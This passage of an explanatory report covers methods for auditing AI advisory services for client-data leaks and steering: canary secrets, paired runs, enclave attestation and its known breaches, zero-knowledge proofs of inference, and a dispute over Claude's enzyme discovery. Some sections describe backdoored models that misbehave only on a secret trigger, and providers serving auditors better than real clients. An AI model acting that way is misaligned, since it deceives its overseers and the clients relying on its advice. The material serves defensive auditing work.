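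Whether two models seem to agree too often also depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more often than chance would predict merely because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are very hard, and two models get all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong. Each scores 50 per cent, so if their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on half the questions, on average. Instead, their results match on every question, although neither model has influenced the other. A researcher can adjust for difficulty, but often has to estimate it from how many models got each question wrong, which is partly what the researcher is trying to explain.

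Kim and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting only matching wrong answers. But a badly worded question may still lead everyone, people included, to the same mistake. If Alder and Birch receive matching valuations, an auditor has reason to investigate but has not yet found a fault. Cedar's later profits, or valuations by people who did not use the advisor, would help show whether the shared valuation was good.

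Even accurate advice can do harm if enough clients follow it at once. Suppose the advisor correctly tells 1,000 companies that one small bank is slightly riskier than its competitors, and that they can move their deposits at no cost. Any one company could do so without harm, but if all of them withdraw their money in the same week, they may bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Only the provider could have known how many companies were getting the same advice.

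## What can test questions and planted secrets reveal?

An auditor can look for leaks and bias by posing as several clients, without reading any real client's conversations. The auditor opens a few accounts, invents a business for each and watches what the service does with their made-up secrets. This puts no real client's information at risk, and the auditor can do much of it without the provider's help, although the provider's terms may forbid invented customers.

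### Planting a secret

A *canary* is a unique false secret planted with one client to see whether it surfaces with another. Suppose the auditor opens two accounts, one standing in for Alder and the other for Birch, and pretends that both are bidding for Maple, a made-up company. Using the real Cedar would be reckless, because a leaked rumor of a false bid could move its share price.

The auditor picks a random limit for Alder's stand-in, such as £612,847,391. An advisor guessing nine-digit numbers at random would hit that figure roughly once in a billion tries. A round figure such as £600 million would be a poor choice because an advisor could arrive at it without using the planted secret.

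The auditor, acting as Alder's stand-in, then types the number into a conversation. The auditor puts a different number in an uploaded document and another in a note that an agent saves to its memory. If a number leaks, the auditor can then also tell which route it took.

The auditor uses the other account to ask what a rival might pay for Maple, tells an agent to find everything it can about the company, and asks the model to complete a sentence that begins with the first few digits. Cached text may expire within minutes, while training takes months, so the auditor has to ask soon after planting the secret and again whenever the provider releases a new model.

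Finally, a program searches all the answers for the planted numbers. It also searches for numbers that the auditor generated in the same way but never gave to anyone. If those turn up too, something is wrong with the test.

A planted number that turns up in the other account is close to conclusive evidence of a breach, but a clean answer is much weaker evidence that there was none. In Ibrahim and colleagues' llama.cpp trials, an auditor who read only the answers would have missed 74 of the 200 breaches, because the models did not repeat the planted code in those answers.

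Canaries can sometimes catch people as well. The auditor can put a web address in a document and share that address nowhere else. If anyone visits it, a person or program has opened the document and followed the link. The visitor may only be a virus scanner, though, and an employee who reads the document without clicking the link goes undetected.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 probes and finds no leak. If each probe had a probability p of exposing one, the chance of finding nothing would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.1 per cent, meaning that if the rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. For any clean test of n probes, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3 ÷ n.

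A leak rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 leaks in a million sessions. The auditor would need about three million probes without a leak to lower the limit to one in a million.

The 0.1 per cent limit assumes that a probe detects every leak. If it detects only 63 per cent, as in the llama.cpp trials, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent. For the model that repeated the code only once in 50 attempts, the limit would be 5 per cent. An auditor can measure the detection rate by deliberately creating a leak in a test copy of the service and counting how often the probes detect it.

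The probes must also be independent. Suppose a fault merges the records of one pair of accounts in every hundred. An auditor who sends all 3,000 probes through a single pair has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If the auditor tests 300 different pairs, that chance falls to about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰).

The advisor may also leak a secret in different words. If it tells Birch's stand-in that a rival "might go a little above £610 million", a search for the exact number would miss the leak. The auditor could count any figure between £605 million and £620 million as a leak, but then answers that leak nothing would sometimes match by chance.

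Suppose 2 per cent of answers match the secret by luck. The auditor can allow for this by planting the secret before 1,500 probes and not before another 1,500. Luck should produce about 30 matches in each group, and the groups will often differ by seven or eight by chance. A leak in one answer per thousand would add only one or two matches, too few to distinguish from luck. The looser search can therefore find reworded leaks only if they are common.

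An odd fact survives rewording better than a number does. Alder's stand-in might confide that it will withdraw unless the seller keeps a warehouse in Tromsø. A reader would still recognise this if the advisor translated or summarised it. But a very odd secret may not leak the way a real one would, because a search for documents about Maple's value might never retrieve a page about a warehouse.

### Testing a claim of differential privacy

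Canaries can also test a provider's claim that it trained a model with differential privacy. Suppose the provider promises ε = 1 for each record. The auditor writes 1,000 false records, each containing a random code, and tosses a coin for each. The provider adds only the records whose coins landed heads to its training data.

After training, the auditor compares the probability the model assigns to each code with the probabilities it assigns to similar codes that nobody used. A code with an unusually high probability was probably in the training data. The auditor picks the 200 records with the clearest results and guesses whether each was in the training data.

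If the provider's claim is true, each guess has at most a 73 per cent chance of being right, by the same calculation that limited Birch's confidence about Alder's ceiling. This holds for each record even if the auditor knows how all the other coins fell. The auditor should therefore get at most about 146 of the 200 right on average, and would get 160 or more right less than one time in 50. If the auditor gets 180 right, the claim is almost certainly false. Guessing right 90 per cent of the time would require an ε of about 2.2.

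A poor score does not confirm the claim, because a better guessing method might have scored well. The test also requires the provider's cooperation, and the provider could apply the promised protection only to the run the auditor tests.

### Changing only Alder's conversation

Canaries work best for secrets that the advisor repeats more or less intact. A subtler leak might only shift Birch's advice, as when the advisor suggests a slightly higher bid because it has seen Alder's. To detect this, the auditor needs *paired runs*, because a single run cannot show what advice Birch would have received if Alder had said something else.

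The auditor changes only Alder's limit in a test copy of the service, from £840 million to £900 million, and compares the bids that the advisor suggests to Birch's stand-in under each limit. Suppose those bids vary at random with a standard deviation of £30 million. If the auditor runs each version 100 times, the two average bids will often differ by several million pounds by chance, and only a gap of more than about £8 million would be unusual. The auditor would need about 3,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of £2 million.

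The auditor can remove much of this noise by starting the software's random choices from the same number, called a *seed*, in both runs. Any difference in Birch's answer would then count as a finding if the server always calculated in exactly the same way. But servers often process several requests together, and the grouping can change how they round their calculations, which occasionally changes a word. The auditor should therefore also run the £840 million version twice to see how much the answers differ when nothing has changed.

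Comparing average bids would miss a leak that showed up in some other way, such as a more urgent tone. To catch leaks without knowing in advance what they look like, the auditor can train a program on some of the answers to tell the two versions apart, then test it on new ones. If no information leaks, the program should be right half the time. If it is right on about 540 of 1,000 new answers, something probably leaked, since guessing would produce a score that high less than 1 per cent of the time.

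This method is bad at finding rare leaks. If only one answer in a thousand gives Alder away, a perfect program would be right 50.05 per cent of the time, and the auditor would need millions of runs to distinguish that from chance. Canaries are better for finding leaks that are rare but blatant.

Running many comparisons produces false alarms. If the auditor tries 50 questions on each of 20 features and flags any result that chance would produce one time in 20, the auditor will flag about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons even if the service is perfect. Repeating those 50 with fresh runs should clear nearly all of them.

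### Asking the same question as different clients

The auditor can test for steering by submitting matched cases to the service under different identities, just as investigators of hiring discrimination send employers identical job applications under different names. Paired runs cannot detect steering, because it does not depend on what Alder says.

Suppose the auditor has 400 sets of company accounts. For each set, a stand-in for a buyer and a stand-in for a seller separately ask the advisor what the company is worth. The honest answer is the same for both. An advisor that favours closing deals would tend to give buyers a higher figure and sellers a lower one, while an advisor that flatters its clients would do the opposite. If the two answers typically differ by 8 per cent through chance, the average difference over 400 pairs should be off by only about 0.4 per cent (8 ÷ √400). A gap of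 5 per cent would be obvious, and 1 per cent would be close to the smallest gap the auditor could detect.

To look for self-interest, the auditor could choose companies in which the provider owns shares and submit their accounts twice, under the real name and an invented one. A higher valuation under the real name may reflect a strong brand that the accounts don't show rather than bias, so the auditor also needs a comparison group of similar companies in which the provider has no stake. If real names add 6 per cent to valuations in the first group and 1 per cent in the second, the difference of 5 percentage points needs an explanation.

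If the advisor inflates every valuation equally, these comparisons will not reveal the bias. The auditor then needs an outside standard, such as the prices of companies sold after the model finished training, which the model cannot have learned. But if most of the bidders used the same advisor, its bias may have raised those prices too, and the inflated valuations would look accurate.

Sudden changes are easier to catch. An auditor who asked the advisor the same 200 questions every day would probably notice a new 5 per cent tilt in its answers within a day, even if nobody outside the provider could see that the advisor's standing instructions had changed.

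### Conditions that nobody tried

The 0.1 per cent limit applies only to sessions like those the auditor tried. An advisor might leak only in the last two days of an auction, or only to one favoured client. If the auditor never creates those conditions, increasing the number of clean probes from three thousand to three million provides no more evidence about them.

Varying the cases widely and drawing them at random helps the auditor find accidental faults. Deliberate faults are harder to find, because a dishonest provider could make the advisor misbehave only when a document contains a particular string of 20 random letters and digits. There are about 10³¹ such strings, so the auditor would have no realistic chance of guessing the right one. The auditor's accounts are also new, and their questions are about companies with no history, so the provider might recognise them and give them honest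 service.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) a limit on what test questions can reveal about *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Whoever trains a classifier can plant a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering the input. If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, a tester who can choose inputs and see outputs, but cannot look inside the model, has no way to tell it from one without the backdoor using a realistic amount of computing power. Nor can the tester find even one input on which the two differ.

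For models trained by one particular method, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, if we further assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The theorem shows only that a dishonest trainer could defeat such tests, and is not evidence that any provider has done so. It does not directly cover language models, nor does it cover accidental faults. A hidden backdoor in an AI advisor would be more useful for steering advice than for leaking secrets, because it cannot reveal a ceiling that is in neither the weights nor Birch's context. Someone with the key could hide a trigger in a document that Alder will upload, and the advisor might then undervalue Cedar.

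### The Copenhagen dispute

In the autumn of 2026, a biologist began to suspect that an AI company had benefited from his confidential work. His case shows how hard such a suspicion is to investigate when nobody planted a canary in advance.

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the find was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Earlier studies had already identified the system's reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic presented a partner gene beside it and a long row of repeated DNA as new. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

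By then, Mario Rodríguez Mestre and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had already spent four years on these enzymes, according to Mestre, who is a computational biologist. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that they had not published their findings but had shared some with Claude, which they used to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

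Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't answer Mestre, because his work was unpublished. The other two do, if they are true, but Anthropic did not make clear whether "user transcripts" includes material that Claude fetched from elsewhere. Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, that Claude could also reach parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages.

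Mestre claims less than the headlines suggested. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot show that it did. According to Recul, he finds it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He told Anadolu Ajansı that the agents had received a narrow task and data that experts had already processed. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without help from his work. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

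Both groups could have ended up with the same finding in at least four ways. Claude may have found it independently. Anthropic's scientists may have pointed the agents towards it, using knowledge already circulating among specialists. Claude may have learned about it in training, from Mestre's conversations or files. Or his material may have reached the agents or the scientists directly while they were working.

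Independent discovery is quite plausible. Mestre says most of the genetic data behind his work came from public databases, so another group could find the same genes in the same viruses. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." This familiarity makes a second discovery less surprising, but also makes it easier to believe that Anthropic's scientists had heard of the enzymes. Another scientist pointed out to CNN that four of the six people who wrote the technical report are senior molecular biologists.

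That report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence for independence. It says the agents' session records show Claude noticing the repeats while examining the DNA directly, and links this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. According to Bot Mutiny, the report also says the search ran without human intervention and Anthropic's scientists directed only the analysis that followed.

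Complete session records, including the instructions the agents received, would help a great deal in determining whether anyone had steered the search or put Mestre's files into an agent's context. They would be less useful for ruling out training on his drafts. A model that had learned from the drafts that such repeats were interesting might also examine the DNA and remark on them, and its session record could look the same as that of a model that had never seen the drafts.

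To test that explanation, someone would have to search the training data for distinctive sentences from Mestre's drafts and the files Claude had opened for him. Access logs would show whether any employee had read his conversations. His account settings would also matter, because the privacy policy in the Heppner case allowed Anthropic to train on users' conversations. Anthropic's denial is about what it did, and only its own records could confirm it.

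Mestre's team's private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", might serve as an accidental canary. If a model trained before the dispute connected that word with these enzymes, it might have learned the connection from the team. But the viruses are called jumbo phages, and a known group of bacterial reverse transcriptases is called retrons, so a model could come up with the same name independently. The test is also useless for later models, because newspapers have now printed the nickname. A mistake in Mestre's drafts that reappeared in Anthropic's work would be better evidence.

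Mestre says his team knew of the repeats more than a year before the announcement. An auditor could also rerun the search, with the same instructions and data, on a model that finished training before the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that model also picked out the system, its successor would not have needed Mestre's work to find it. If it failed, the newer model might still have succeeded because it was better at biology. The auditor could check this by having both models look for other unusual systems that Mestre had never discussed with Claude. If the newer model improved as much on those as on Mestre's enzymes, greater ability would be the likelier explanation. A striking improvement on Mestre's enzymes alone would support his suspicion.

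To separate Claude's contribution from the scientists', the auditor could rerun the search many times with vaguer instructions and less carefully prepared data. The agents reduced 3,500 candidate systems to 20 that they wrote up for people to read. If Mestre's enzymes reached the final 20 in most of these runs, the original instructions probably mattered little.

As of mid-October, nobody had published evidence that settled the matter. If Mestre's information did move, it went from a client to the provider, which is closer to self-dealing than to a leak between Alder and Birch. Separating his account from other customers' accounts would not have prevented this. That would take a barrier between clients' conversations and the provider's own research. Anthropic says that a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory's experiments, so an auditor would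 have to check both what that team can use for training and what its members can read.

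## Can a provider prove which system handled a client's data?

Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, but Mestre could not check this, because a client of an AI service normally sees only the answers. A provider can offer better evidence than its word by running the advisor in a secure enclave, whose hardware signs a statement identifying the software inside. It can also attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it.

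### Checking the software before sending anything

Encryption has long protected files on a disk and messages crossing a network. But Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a question sits unencrypted in the server's memory while a model works on it. An enclave encrypts that memory too, using keys that stay inside the processor. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it is running. Alder can check this statement before typing in its ceiling of £840 million.

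The check relies on *hashes*, short fingerprints that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one character of a program changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash. The provider publishes the advisor's source code and the hash of the finished program in a public log that it can add to but not alter. Outsiders can build the program from the source code and confirm that its hash matches the published one.

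When the server starts, its hardware *measures* each piece of software before running it. It begins with m₀ = 0, and for each piece sᵢ it computes

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(sᵢ))

where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on their order. If the provider slipped in a program that copies conversations as the third of five pieces, the last three measurements would all be different, and nothing loaded later could change them back.

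Alder's software now sends the server a random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing the final measurement, the random number and a public encryption key. The random number shows that the statement is fresh and not a recording from before the provider changed the software. The enclave created the encryption key itself and never releases the matching private key. The chip signs the statement with an internal key that the chip's maker has certified as genuine.

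Alder's software checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and looks for the measurement in the public log. If everything matches, it encrypts Alder's question so only that enclave can read it; otherwise, it sends nothing.

If the statement did not include the encryption key, the provider could show Alder a genuine attestation from an honest server and then send Alder's question to a different one. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar flaw at Venice, which resells private AI services. The enclave encrypted its answers with a key sent in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's own server rewrote every time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Volunteers had done four reviews of the code since March, one of them by Miller, and missed the flaw.

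### Apple, Google and the business market

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or Mac can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system as built specifically for private AI processing. Apple promised to publish the software of every version it puts into service (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device will send data only to a server that can attest to running software on the public list.

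Attestation also depends on someone having set up the hardware properly, which a user cannot see. For that, Apple relies on more traditional evidence, a controls report for the year to July 2025 in which its managers vouch for the system that prepares these servers (Apple, 2025).

Google launched its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs models on chips that Google designs. Google says these chips run only attested software, which administrators cannot get into. A large model needs many servers, so the servers also check one another's attestations before exchanging data. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, including its overall design and the software that sets up encrypted connections. It did not review the part that runs on AMD's enclave technology.

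Apple and Google design chips and also run the services, so a user who checks the signature may still be relying on the company being checked. A provider that uses Intel, AMD or Nvidia chips at least has another company certify them.

Both systems serve people's own devices, and businesses had fewer options in late 2026. Kerner reports that the Canadian company Cohere began offering enclaves in September with Model Vault, a service that already gave each client separate equipment. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can read the clients' data. It also plans to publish all the software that runs the service, so auditors can confirm that the software does not log or export anything. Until then, a client could verify the software's hash without knowing what the software does.

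OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American AI companies, were further behind. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs had published a design in which a separate server releases decryption keys only to machines with the right measurements. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch", as quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (August 2026). According to that article, the best proof a company could get from a service in actual use was a log, and Amazon's Bedrock doesn't record requests unless the customer turns logging on.

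Some large companies therefore rely on zero data retention or on servers cut off from outside networks, according to Haslam's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (2026). A disconnected server would keep Alder's ceiling from Birch without attestation, but Alder would have to pay for the equipment and find a good model whose owner lets it run there.

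### Genuine attestations and faulty software

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a known hash, and that this software holds the key Alder is using. The software could still leak client data. For example, if the published program shares a cache between clients, Birch may be able to confirm a guess about Alder's documents even though both attestations are valid.

Miller describes two serious failures in November 2026 at smaller companies that already sell AI in enclaves. NEAR AI used a free program called SGLang to run its models inside the enclave. One of SGLang's administrative functions could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI had never set the password meant to protect it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, to run malicious code, even though the enclave hardware worked as designed.

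A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing every version since July. In August it reported the missing password, and in September it warned that only NEAR AI's own software kept outsiders from reaching those functions. It missed both flaws the attacker used. Because the code was public, an outsider was able to find half of the problem months early, but nobody fixed it in time.

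The other company, Phala, promised zero data retention and offered attestation as evidence. The security researcher HD Moore planted canaries in questions to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller argues that the enclave should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A client whose software refused every server without a valid attestation would have been safer than one who relied on Phala's description of its service.

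Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that several of them share. None of the providers he knows of offers rewards to people who report flaws in it.

Attestation gives even less evidence of loyalty. The provider can include the model's weights and standing instructions in the measurement, which would let Birch confirm that it is getting the same model and instructions as everyone else. A change like the one someone made to Grok's instructions in May 2025 would then produce a new measurement. But a model that persuades every bidder to offer 5 per cent more would still pass this check.

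Even with attestation, Alder still has to trust several parties:

- The chip's maker certifies the signing keys. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter's objection that the maker could share access with others, willingly or under compulsion.
- The people who review the published code must be competent, and somebody must actually review it.
- Whoever keeps the public log must show everyone the same list. Otherwise the provider could give Alder a special version that no reviewer has seen.
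- The software on Alder's side must really carry out the checks. If the provider supplied it, Alder needs someone to examine that as well.
- Anyone who can physically reach the server must leave its hardware alone.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, named after *trusted execution environment*, another term for an enclave. The attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and record the traffic between them (SecurityWeek). According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers built their interposer from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000.

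The traffic is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt it deterministically, so an observer can tell when the processor writes the same value to the same address again. Enough of these repeats, collected while the processor is using a secret key, can reveal the key. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current enclaves, including some of the keys that sign attestations. They took some of these from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

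With a stolen signing key, a dishonest provider could run the advisor on an unprotected computer and sign a statement that the advisor was running in an enclave. Alder's software would accept the statement as valid and send the ceiling. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A stolen signing key doesn't automatically decrypt conversations that have already finished, provided the enclave used a new encryption key for each one and then erased it.

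Researchers had released two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, weeks before TEE.fail. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix after TEE.fail. Nvidia says its enclaves do not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze.

That exclusion is reasonable for a company worried about remote hackers, but much less reassuring to Alder, because the provider it wants to guard against may own the servers or have physical access to them. The provider could reduce the risk by renting locked, monitored machines in another company's data centre, so that tampering would require the help of both companies. NCC Group's review of Google's system left out the AMD platform and finished the month before TEE.fail appeared. An auditor who leaves out a component because its maker vouches for it can miss this kind of problem.

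### Proving which model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of hardware to show that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about its inputs. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its model, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the client's question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes using these proofs to catch an intermediary that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

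It may seem impossible to check billions of multiplications without repeating them, but a simple case shows how it can work. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying *matrices*, large tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 64 billion multiplications. The client can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check that

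A(Br) = Cr

which takes about 48 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p and C is wrong anywhere, the check will miss the error with a probability of at most 1/p. With a prime of about two billion, that is one chance in two billion. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks, and the client needs only the commitment, not the weights.

These proofs have become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system from MoonMath.ai that can prove a whole reply from a model with 32 billion weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles a model with about 400 billion weights, though the model uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found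 that proofs on an ordinary processor remain slow even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve, without a graphics chip (2026) | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
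| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | The next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

Producing a proof still takes far more work than producing the answer. Solberg puts the ratio at 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) gives a figure of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That much extra work might be acceptable for a valuation in an £840 million takeover, but not for every routine question.

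The proofs also require exact arithmetic, but a server's rounding can vary, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's test, Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model gave a different most likely token than the original did about 14 per cent of the time. The provider has to give clients the whole-number version, which is slightly less accurate, because a proof about one version is no evidence about the other.

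Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are already public. Batching is a more immediate danger for Alder. If the provider proved answers to several clients in one batch, everyone who checked the batch could learn the others' questions, so the proof would reveal Alder's secrets to Birch. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, although by default each one covers only a single token. A looser option covers a whole reply, but a reply that the provider has cut short would still pass.

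A method that needs less computation checks only a random part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along one path through the model. The client checks them in about 12 milliseconds. This should often catch a provider that has swapped the whole model, because most of the numbers would be wrong, but it would usually miss one that altered only a few numbers.

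A proof that covers the whole reply could help rule out a leak. Suppose the provider committed to its weights on 1 March, Alder first mentioned its ceiling on 10 March, and Birch can see the full context used to produce its answer. If the ceiling was in neither the weights nor the context, the model could not have used it.

The provider could still cheat by choosing among genuine replies. It might generate 1,000 replies with different random choices, each with a valid proof, and send Birch the one closest to £842 million. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the client supplies, but FlashProve does not check those choices.

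Providers also like to keep their standing instructions secret, so Birch can't inspect the context. A provider could commit to one set of instructions for all its clients and prove that it used them each time. An auditor could then read the instructions once, without reading any conversations.

### Proofs about training data

A provider could in principle prove that it trained a model on a particular collection of text and nothing else. It would commit to the starting weights, the training data and the final weights, then prove that running the training procedure on that data turns the starting weights into the final ones.

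Alder would also want proof that its conversations were not in the collection. The provider could sort the hashes of all the training documents and commit to the sorted list. To show that a conversation is missing, it reveals the two neighbouring entries that the conversation's hash would fall between. Alder learns nothing about anyone else's text from these two hashes. However, this shows only that an exact copy is missing. If the provider removed one comma, or trained on a summary, the hash would be different and the proof would still succeed.

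Computing time is a greater obstacle to proving training than to proving single answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took a little over two minutes per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. Proving the calculations that the system covers took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for a passage of 512 tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens. At 130.6 seconds per passage, one machine would need about 8,000 years to prove those calculations for one trillion tokens.

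An auditor would therefore have to check a random sample of training steps. The auditor could catch a provider that routinely trains on clients' conversations, but would probably miss a single use. If the provider used Alder's memo in one step out of a million and the auditor checked 1,000 steps, the chance of finding it would be 0.1 per cent.

### The copy outside the proof

Each of these proofs covers one computation, so it cannot show that no other computation used a copy of the data. Suppose Alder sends its ceiling to the provider in readable form, and the provider returns an answer with a valid proof. One of the provider's traders also reads a copy of the question and buys Cedar's shares. The proof is still valid because it covers only the computation that produced the answer. To rule out such a copy, the provider would have to account for everything all its computers did and everyone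 who looked at their screens.

Enclaves narrow this gap by controlling where the data can be decrypted. If Alder encrypts its question to the enclave, the provider can copy the encrypted text, but its traders can't read it. Instead of searching the whole company for copies, an auditor can concentrate on what leaves the enclave, including answers, error reports, usage statistics and anything sent to other servers.

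Saved conversations are harder to protect because the advisor has to open them again later, perhaps after the provider has updated the software. Someone must decide which new versions get the key that decrypts the conversations. If the provider can approve any version, it can write and approve one that exports every saved conversation. The public log would show that a new version existed, but Alder's old conversations might be exported before anyone read the code. It would be safer to require consent from Alder or an outside reviewer before each new version gets the key.

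### Hiding who is asking

A provider can also design its system so that it does not know whose question it is answering. Apple's and Google's systems both include this kind of *anonymous access*. According to 9to5Mac, Apple aims to ensure that even an attacker inside one of its data centres would have no technical way to target a particular user's data. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) describes how Apple combines anonymous authorisation with attestation and public records of its software.

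Anonymous access usually requires a *relay* run by another company. Alder encrypts its question so that the provider's enclave can read it but the relay can't. The relay forwards the question without Alder's internet address, so the enclave has no record of where it came from. The relay company can still see that Alder sent something, and if the two companies compared records, they could link the question to Alder.

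The provider still needs to know that somebody has paid. One solution is a *blind signature*. The provider publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps secret a third, d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number (ignoring multiples of N). Alder picks a random token t and disguises it with another random number, r. It pays the provider to sign the disguised token, t × rᵉ. The provider returns

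(t × rᵉ)ᵈ = tᵈ × r

and Alder divides by r to get tᵈ, a valid signature on a token that the provider has never seen. When Alder later spends the token, the provider can confirm the signature but can't tell which of its clients bought it. Practical versions add safeguards against forged tokens.

Anonymity can fail in other ways. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found that response times in Google's relay could unmask users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from its many simultaneous users obscures the pattern. A specialised advisor with 50 clients would have much less traffic to obscure it. A client's questions may also identify it, since only a few companies would want to know how Alder should finance a bid for Cedar.

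Where it works, anonymous access makes some kinds of misuse harder, but the provider could still steer all its clients at once. A provider that can't recognise Birch can't easily give it special help, and one that can't recognise an auditor's test accounts can't behave better for them than for its real clients.

The most obvious drawback is that the provider has no account in which to save Alder's conversations for next time. Alder can keep its own history and send the relevant parts with each question, but it then has to store that history securely and pay for the model to reread the parts it sends. Using one pseudonym for the whole project would be more convenient, but it would let the provider link all the questions about Cedar, and one careless mention of Alder's name would reveal that they all came from Alder.

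The provider also can't run the usual conflict checks, because it doesn't know who its clients are. It could still treat them all as competitors, but it could not warn Alder that it was also advising Birch, or ask both for their consent.

Misuse monitoring is harder for the same reason. Anthropic began retaining text to find patterns of misuse, which would be much harder to see if every request came with a different, unlinked token. The provider can check each question inside the enclave and limit how many tokens each client buys in a day. That would slow an attacker, but the provider still wouldn't know which client to ban.

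## Can an auditor compare clients' conversations without reading them?

Attestation can show Alder and Birch which software answered them, but not whether it steered them both. To find that out, someone has to compare their conversations, and neither client wants an outsider to do that. Cryptographers have devised ways to compare private data while revealing only the result, and AI companies have built systems that read conversations and report only general patterns.

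### Finding identical text

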